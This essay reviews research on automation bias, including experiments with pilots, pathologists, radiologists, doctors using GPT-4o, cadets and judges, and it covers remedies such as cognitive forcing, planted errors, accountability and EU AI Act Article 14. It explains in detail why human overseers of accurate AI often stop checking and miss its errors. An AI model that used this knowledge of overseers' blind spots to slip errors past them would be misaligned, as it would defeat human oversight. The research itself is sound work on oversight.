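Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. (The 97% looks odd beside the 82%, but on the unannounced events the researchers counted any response as noticing, even a wrong one.)

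The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The averages imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Their accuracy was therefore 13 percentage points higher when the aid was right and 52 points lower when it was wrong. If students had trusted it just as much, an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time would have done more harm than good.

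The students underestimated how reliable the aid was but still made errors by relying on it, so blind faith doesn't explain those errors very well. On average, they thought the aid announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time. The true figure for both was 94%. Students who thought it gave more bad instructions did follow fewer of them, but this may just mean that people who caught the aid's mistakes remembered them when the researchers asked.

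Experienced pilots also accept wrong machine advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the rule but didn't apply it, much like the people in the debiasing studies who failed to use a lesson without a cue.

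### Where attention goes

Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people make these errors because they like to save effort, slack off when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. If sharing a task with a machine makes people less careful, a human partner might not help much either. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, whether or not they had a partner. But the partners also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not give monitoring their full attention.

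*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) explains both problems mainly in terms of attention. People with several tasks can't watch them all closely, so when an aid handles one well, they give more attention to the others, which is usually sensible. When nothing goes wrong, they check the aid even less. When it fails, they may be looking elsewhere, or they may look directly at a gauge that contradicts the aid without taking in the reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

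This account fits the flight simulator well, because the joystick competed with the gauges for attention, but it fits less well when people have only one task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found automation bias in single-task settings too, possibly because the machine's output was hard to verify. A developer with no other work might still accept the assistant's judgment if checking it meant reading thousands of files.

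### Why a mostly right assistant is the hard case

Accepting a machine's output unchecked is often a reasonable decision. Suppose the output is right with probability p, and a check would expose an error with probability d. If catching an error saves a loss L, and the check costs k, then checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > k$$

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. If an automated check blocks 89% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's did in its tester study, and none of the safe ones, about 982 commands get through, of which roughly two are dangerous. A developer who reads all of them at half a minute each will spend almost four hours for every dangerous command they see. If they recognise only 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, they will spend about 27 hours for each one they catch. That is far too long to spend protecting a scratch folder, though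 it could be worth it for a hospital's records.

As a machine improves, it makes fewer errors for people to find, and people may also get worse at finding them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So as p rises, d can fall, which makes checking even less worthwhile.

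A more accurate assistant can leave fewer uncaught errors even if the overseer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an assistant's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, while the share of its errors that the overseer catches drops from 60% to 20%. Uncaught errors fall from 4% of outputs to 1.6%. The institution is safer, but almost all of that safety now comes from the assistant's accuracy. If the institution approved the assistant for dangerous work on the assumption that a person would catch most of its mistakes, it is relying on a safeguard that has largely stopped working.

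### Counting reversals

In their 2012 review of automation bias, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed a way to separate the mistakes a machine causes from those people would have made anyway. Researchers record people's own answers, show them wrong advice, and count how often they change a correct answer to an incorrect one. In the medical studies they reviewed, these reversals occurred at rates of 6% to 11%. The method measures only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and not errors they make when the machine gives no advice.

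Rosbach and colleagues used this method with 28 experts in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. This percentage helps determine whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, and an overestimate can lead to a false negative result. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

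The AI was a working model, and its mistakes were real. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the researchers also marked answers right or wrong using a single threshold of 25%, and in 67 of the 560 assisted judgments, experts switched from their first-round side of that threshold to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

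Rosbach and colleagues report that 7% of assisted judgments (38 of 560) were harmful reversals, in which an expert gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. But this could happen only when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, which excludes many of the 560 judgments. An overseer's employer needs the rate among the remaining cases, which must be higher than 7%. If there were 140 such cases, a hypothetical figure, the rate would be 27%.

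Some of the reversals would probably have happened without the AI. An expert who says 24% one week and 26% two weeks later has crossed the threshold, even though the estimate has barely changed. Since nobody judged the images twice without help, the experiment can't separate this ordinary variation from the AI's influence. The experts also always used the AI in the second round, so practice may account for some of the improvement in accuracy.

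#### Part of the way towards the machine

People don't have to adopt a machine's answer outright to be misled by it. Psychologists measure partial movement with the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. In a regression predicting experts' final estimates, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.44 on the AI's estimate and 0.55 on the expert's own initial estimate. At a weight of 0.44, an expert who first estimates 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40% ends up at about 29%. If the first estimate was right, the final one is on the wrong side of the cutoff, yet the expert still feels that they have corrected the AI downwards.

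Averaging two independent estimates is sensible if they are about equally good, so moving almost halfway towards advice, which Rosbach and colleagues call anchoring, is not a bias in itself. The better evidence of bias is that experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

Under the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Each condition had 19 harmful reversals, but the experts' average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. They have fairly good evidence that experts relied on the AI more. Their conclusion about severity is weakly supported, because estimates varied widely and a gap this large between two sets of 19 cases could easily arise by chance.

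### Doctors given planted errors

Language models give wrong answers in fluent prose, often with reasons, which might make those answers more persuasive than a percentage on a screen. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and planted errors in three of the six for the other.

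Doctors in the first group scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those in the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference on those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

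In the trial, planted errors in the AI's advice still substantially harmed doctors' performance after 20 hours of training that included practice in judging AI output. This doesn't show that the training was useless, because every doctor had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Radiologists have done even worse in a similar test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

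| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. This experiment has no unaided scores either, so some of those mammograms may have been difficult. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. A real product's rarer mistakes would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch.

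*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, includes an unaided baseline. It reports that correct AI support raised the chance of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability can't exceed 100%), while incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

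### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested whether military officers, who have to decide fast, are especially likely to follow a machine. In 2025 they ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

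In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These figures have the same weakness as the 7% from pathology, because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets when they counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups.

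Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap. The cadets did pay more attention to the adviser's stated reliability. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. But neither knowledge and experience of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. Practice scores didn't predict the errors either, so the study doesn't establish why the cadets did better.

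### Ignoring good advice

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

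Aversion is hard to measure. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But they counted any failure to switch answers as a rejection, apparently even when someone had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with it. The 702 members of the public had 3,510 easier rounds in total, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 of the easier rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include nearly every such round. The true rate of rejection could be far lower than 45%.

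Medicine offers clearer evidence that people fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned doctors to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so those with access gained very little of the possible improvement.

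Distrust of the model is only one possible explanation. Doctors have to decide what to ask a language model, and a poor question can get a poor answer from a model that would do well on the full case. Some doctors may also have used the model only to confirm a diagnosis they had already made. These problems need different remedies, and telling doctors to trust the model more would help only with distrust.

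#### Following advice when it suits

People can also follow good advice or ignore it depending on a factor that should be irrelevant, such as race. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A court that tracked only how often its judges agreed with the score overall would not see this disparity.

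*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert in any of them. In the second, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this result. It took place shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which may have made the civil servants more cautious.

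Selective use is a particular problem for oversight because it can look like independent judgment, and overriding scores is part of an overseer's job. Only a comparison across many similar cases can show whether an official is acting on information the scores left out or on prejudice.

### What predicts which error

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine as its output gets harder to verify. Having to correct errors has a similar effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment that the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. They varied the quality of the first few suggestions, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether accuracy earned extra pay. People who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably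 because agreeing was less work. People with favourable attitudes towards AI also caught fewer errors than sceptics.

Experience makes people rely less on machines, which protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, for example). Experts who were confident in their unaided judgments relied on it slightly less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. These figures don't show that experienced people were better at telling the AI's good estimates from its bad ones. The radiology results come closer to showing that, because very experienced radiologists did far better than their juniors when the suggestion was wrong and no worse when it was right. *The Influence of Large Language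 Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias among trainees with more training in breast imaging, though its sample was small.

People may also be less likely to follow AI advice if they give their own answer before seeing it. The cadets and pathology experts answered first and usually kept their answers. The radiologists had not recorded an answer when they saw the AI's suggestion, and they followed it far more often. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Cognitive forcing is based on the same idea and makes people record an answer before they see advice.

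The effect of time pressure is less predictable. It made the pathology experts rely more on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments with mixed results, where some found more reliance and others less. A hurried person may accept the machine's answer to save time, or keep their own because considering the machine's would take longer. Either response can lead a developer to wrongly approve a deletion. Approving is the quickest option if the assistant gives no warning, and a developer who is sure that the files are only a cache can dismiss a warning just as quickly.

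## Ways to keep overseers from relying too much on AI

A developer who approves a deletion without opening the directory may have a sensible reason. As an assistant's accuracy p rises, a check that exposes an error with probability d, and so avoids a loss L, eventually stops being worth its effort k. The break-even accuracy is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{k}{dL}$$

Suppose a wrongly approved deletion costs the company $1,000, and a check takes effort worth $2 and exposes half of the assistant's errors. The company gains from checks until the assistant is right 99.6% of the time. But the developer doing the checks doesn't pay the $1,000. If a missed error leads only to an awkward conversation that they would pay $50 to avoid, they have reason to stop checking once the assistant is right 92% of the time.

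| Assistant's accuracy | Loss from a missed error | Benefit of a check to the company | Benefit of a check to the developer | Effort of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000 | $50 | $2.50 | $2 |
| 99% | $1,000 | $5 | $0.25 | $2 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $0.50 | $0.025 | $2 |

Between 92% and 99.6%, the company relies on checks the developer has no incentive to make. If the loss were $100,000, that range would extend to 99.996%.

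Nobody calculates whether each command is worth checking, but people do seem to respond to how much effort a check takes and what they gain from it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice about effort. In one of their experiments, people followed wrong AI advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Other remedies make checking easier or point to the outputs that most need it. Cognitive forcing makes people do some thinking whether or not they consider it worthwhile.

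### Cognitive forcing

The best-known test of cognitive forcing is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time about which ingredient to remove. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, people either recorded their own answer before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

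The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it in 48% of choices under the forcing designs, down from 64% under the plain designs. People with no AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, apparently because people used the AI less when it was right.

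On these figures, forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. The two effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 79% of the time, and with a more accurate AI, forcing would lose more correct answers than it gained. The 5-point loss is uncertain, and people might behave differently with a better AI. Still, using forcing with a very accurate assistant is justified only if a missed flaw does more damage than a wrongly rejected suggestion, as it usually does when the flaw would delete a backup.

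Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, notes that forcing worsened automation bias in some studies.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on tasks closer to a coding agent's work. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a step-by-step plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered short quizzes about the assumptions behind the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did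 both, and a fourth did neither.

People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. Only these two groups differed significantly in over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but people who did it did not differ significantly from people who had no exercise.

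The study's statistics are also hard to reconcile. In the raw scores, the assumptions group was more accurate than the group with no exercise, but in a regression that adjusts for personal differences, it was much less accurate. The same regression has people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, again the reverse of the raw scores, so the signs of its coefficients may be reversed. If they are, the exercise may well have helped. It does at least direct people to the right thing to check, which in the backup case is the dangerous assumption that the directory holds only temporary files.

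Forcing designs take time, and people may resent them. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Buçinca's participants disliked the interventions, though their ratings suggest only mild dislike. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the plain ones 3.78, which is not a significant difference. The article also quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to accept the extra effort more readily than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems.

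A more serious drawback is that forcing seems to work best for people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait called "need for cognition"). In the psychiatric experiment, it failed particularly among people low in this trait, who may need help most.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

People often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the assistant is competent, even though an explanation should let the overseer see where the assistant went wrong. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

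Vasconcelos and colleagues thought explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as solving the problem. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, while people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

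On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. On the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, because following a coloured line takes far less effort than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than a suggestion alone, since people had to trace each step themselves. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody followed a wrong suggestion in that version, but only 15 people saw it.

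The blue line shows that people will reject advice they can see is wrong. But to change the colour in the right place, the software must already have found the error, so it could have withdrawn the suggestion instead. Every wrong answer in the mazes also had a visible flaw, whereas a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and a reader may see no flaw in that reason.

Later work broadly supports the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* describes one study in which people were better at verifying and correcting a data analysis when the AI broke it into steps and assumptions they could edit. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. A complete solution takes longer to read but leaves the reader fewer gaps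 to fill in.

"These are stale cache files" is a poor explanation for the developer, who would have to open the directory anyway to confirm it. A list of the largest files with their dates would be much quicker to check, and an assistant could provide it with or without a verdict.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the overseer which outputs are most likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 100 outputs as uncertain, 40 of which are errors. The developer in the earlier example has reason to check an output only when its chance of error exceeds 8%. Without the display, they can only assume a 5% chance for every output, so they check nothing. With it, the chance is 40% among the marked outputs, so they check those and catch about 20 of the 40 errors. The chance is about 1% among the other 900, so they don't check those, and the ten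 errors there will probably get through.

This works only if the assistant's confidence tracks its accuracy. If it marked 100 outputs at random, the marked and unmarked outputs would still have the same 5% chance of error. An assistant may also be very confident that a folder named "cache" holds a cache, even if it has never opened the folder.

Results from experiments are modest. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, a design that displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not differ significantly from an explanation alone. Knowing that the AI is unsure is of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer either. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate.

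### Warnings and AI-literacy training

Warning people that the assistant can be wrong is easy, and it should make them expect more errors. But a long run of correct outputs then gives them reason to expect fewer. In Fischhoff and Slovic's experiments, warnings alone also did little to reduce overconfidence.

The evidence on automation bias is mostly discouraging too. Skitka's students had been warned about the flight simulator's aid, and the doctors in Pakistan had AI training, yet wrong advice still led both groups into errors. Neither experiment had a group without the warning or training, so these measures may still have helped somewhat.

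A hiring experiment had more positive results. In *Check the box!*, people chose job applicants with an AI system's help. The researchers told some of them that the system could make errors, and this group checked its output more. People who checked more also made better choices. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models when they also get AI-literacy training.

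Specific warnings are probably more useful than general ones. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that outlines tumours and organs for treatment, suggests training clinicians on how reliable the system is in particular situations. Similarly, a warning that an AI assistant can make mistakes applies equally to every command, but a developer who knows that the assistant judges folders by their names can tell which deletions to look into.

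### Planted errors with feedback

An employer can also plant flawed items among those the overseer reviews, then reveal them and say whether the overseer caught them. Airport security services do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting flaws makes them less rare, and missing one has a consequence even when it causes no real harm.

In the earlier example, the developer has no reason to check an assistant that is 99% accurate, because checking is worthwhile only if at least 8% of items contain errors. The company could reach that rate by adding about eight planted errors to every 100 real commands, if missing a planted error costs the developer the same $50. This adds a lot of work, and each planted command must be harmless if the developer approves it.

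Brief practice may be enough to keep overseers from relying too much on AI. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people searching images missed far more targets when these appeared in 1% or 2% of images than when they appeared in half. Rarity changed people's threshold for reporting a target rather than their ability to distinguish targets from other objects. Short retraining periods with many targets and full feedback helped them keep a better threshold when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

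That experiment involved no AI advice, but Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a similar idea with an automated aid in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Unlike the other remedies, planted errors also let a company measure an overseer's hit rate. The hit rate will be misleading if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, and overseers may learn to recognise the planted errors. The company also needs the false-alarm rate to interpret the hit rate.

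### Accountability

Accountability gives overseers a larger personal stake in a missed error. At 99% accuracy, the developer in the example would need a stake of $400 rather than $50 before checking was worth the effort.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Just telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough. In *Check the box!*, this did not make them check more, although telling them about system errors did. The results may differ because Skitka's participants expected to have to justify what they had done.

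What the institution holds people accountable for also matters. A manager who counts only missed errors encourages the developer to reject anything doubtful, while counting only speed encourages them to approve everything. Holding overseers accountable for errors they had no way of finding is unfair and probably useless. For example, if a developer can see only the agent's note, fear of blame won't help them protect the backup.

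### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which is known as automation bias (text published by activeMind.legal).

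Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The delays are 16 and 12 months respectively, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments. The wording of Article 14 has not changed.

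The same amendment weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. The EU said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

#### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, thinks that laws requiring human oversight often rest on a false assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared what they expect of overseers with research on how people use algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

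1. These policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes and correct its biases.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice, sometimes in discriminatory ways.
3. Oversight therefore provides less protection than the policies promise.
4. The promise nevertheless makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and shifts blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

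Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. He does not conclude that governments should remove the human and let the algorithm decide.

Institutions can change the conditions under which people fail at oversight. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) draw on Sterz and colleagues' account of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (for example, not being exhausted), and the motivation to do the job properly. Many of the people in automation bias experiments lacked at least one of these. Besides awareness of automation bias, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output,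 override that output and stop the system.

An imperfect overseer can also be worth having. Anthropic's testers caught a few dangerous commands that the automated check had missed, and each could have deleted a backup.

How well this reply works depends on whether employers will give overseers the right conditions, such as enough time and knowledge. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, which allows less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. More time would have helped, but it would also have reduced the savings that make automated grading attractive. Knowledge can be even harder to provide, because an expert who could quickly recognise every mistake might have little need for the AI.

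The reply therefore doesn't remove the need for the evidence Green demands. If oversight works under some conditions and fails under others, someone has to find out which conditions a particular workplace has.

#### Awareness and the evidence on warnings

Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself. Skitka's students and the pilots who shut down an engine would arguably have met the awareness requirement, yet they made the errors it is meant to prevent. *Check the box!* suggests that telling people about errors can still increase checking, so the requirement may do some good. It is least likely to help when checking is laborious and errors are rare, as they are for someone overseeing a very accurate system.

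The requirement is also hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a warning appears on the screen, but not that the overseer still has it in mind after many cases. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the law focuses on the system's provider and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, the employer, not the provider, decides how much time the overseer has for each case.

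Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Regulators could ask for measurements of how many realistic planted errors an overseer catches, and how often they wrongly flag correct outputs, while working at their normal pace. Regulators could then identify overseers who understand automation bias but still approve nearly everything.

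## The AI's own biases and how they pass to people

Spot checks and planted errors work best against mistakes that stand out. A biased assistant errs in the same direction in case after case, and each answer can look reasonable by itself. An assistant can also reduce one bias while increasing another. BIT's assistant, Pip, weakened the sunk-cost effect but enlarged the decoy effect. An overseer therefore needs to know which biases an assistant has and how easily people pick them up.

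### Rational beliefs, human preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models 16 classic questions from research on human bias, and asked the main models each question 100 times. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is. The other six were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. Answers to the preference questions counted as rational if they fitted expected utility theory, which values each option by weighting its possible outcomes by their probabilities.

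In one pair of preference questions, the model first has $1,000 and chooses between $500 more for certain and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. It then has $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. Both questions offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices every time, while Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both.

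| Model | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered mostly as people do (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Older models showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions correctly, and Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to only one preference question. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their statistical reasoning.

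The belief scores may overstate how well the models reason, because these questions and their answers appear in many textbooks. The anchoring question comes from Tversky and Kahneman, and a model trained on the answer can repeat it without estimating. The large models did worse on a forecasting task with charts of random series. They predicted the next value accurately, but in forecasts five steps ahead they made a typical human error, overestimating how long current highs and lows would last. Adding more information about how the series worked made even their next-step forecasts worse.

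All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management scenarios. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. All seven models' answers shifted towards an irrelevant number, by 16% of the scale on average. Describing the same options as gains or as losses shifted answers by 34% of the scale, but in the opposite direction from people's. The models may have overcorrected for the human bias, and an auditor looking only for human-like errors would miss this reversed effect.

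Longer reasoning by the models did not reliably reduce any of the six biases. However, GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about long deliberation. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that earlier findings conflict on whether stronger models are less prone to anchoring.

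### Warning a model about bias

Bini and colleagues also tried to make the models answer more rationally. One sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about 4% on preference questions and 3% on belief questions. They then tested two longer instructions on three questions about risk. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human bias, with an instruction to avoid those biases, reduced rational answers by about 29%.

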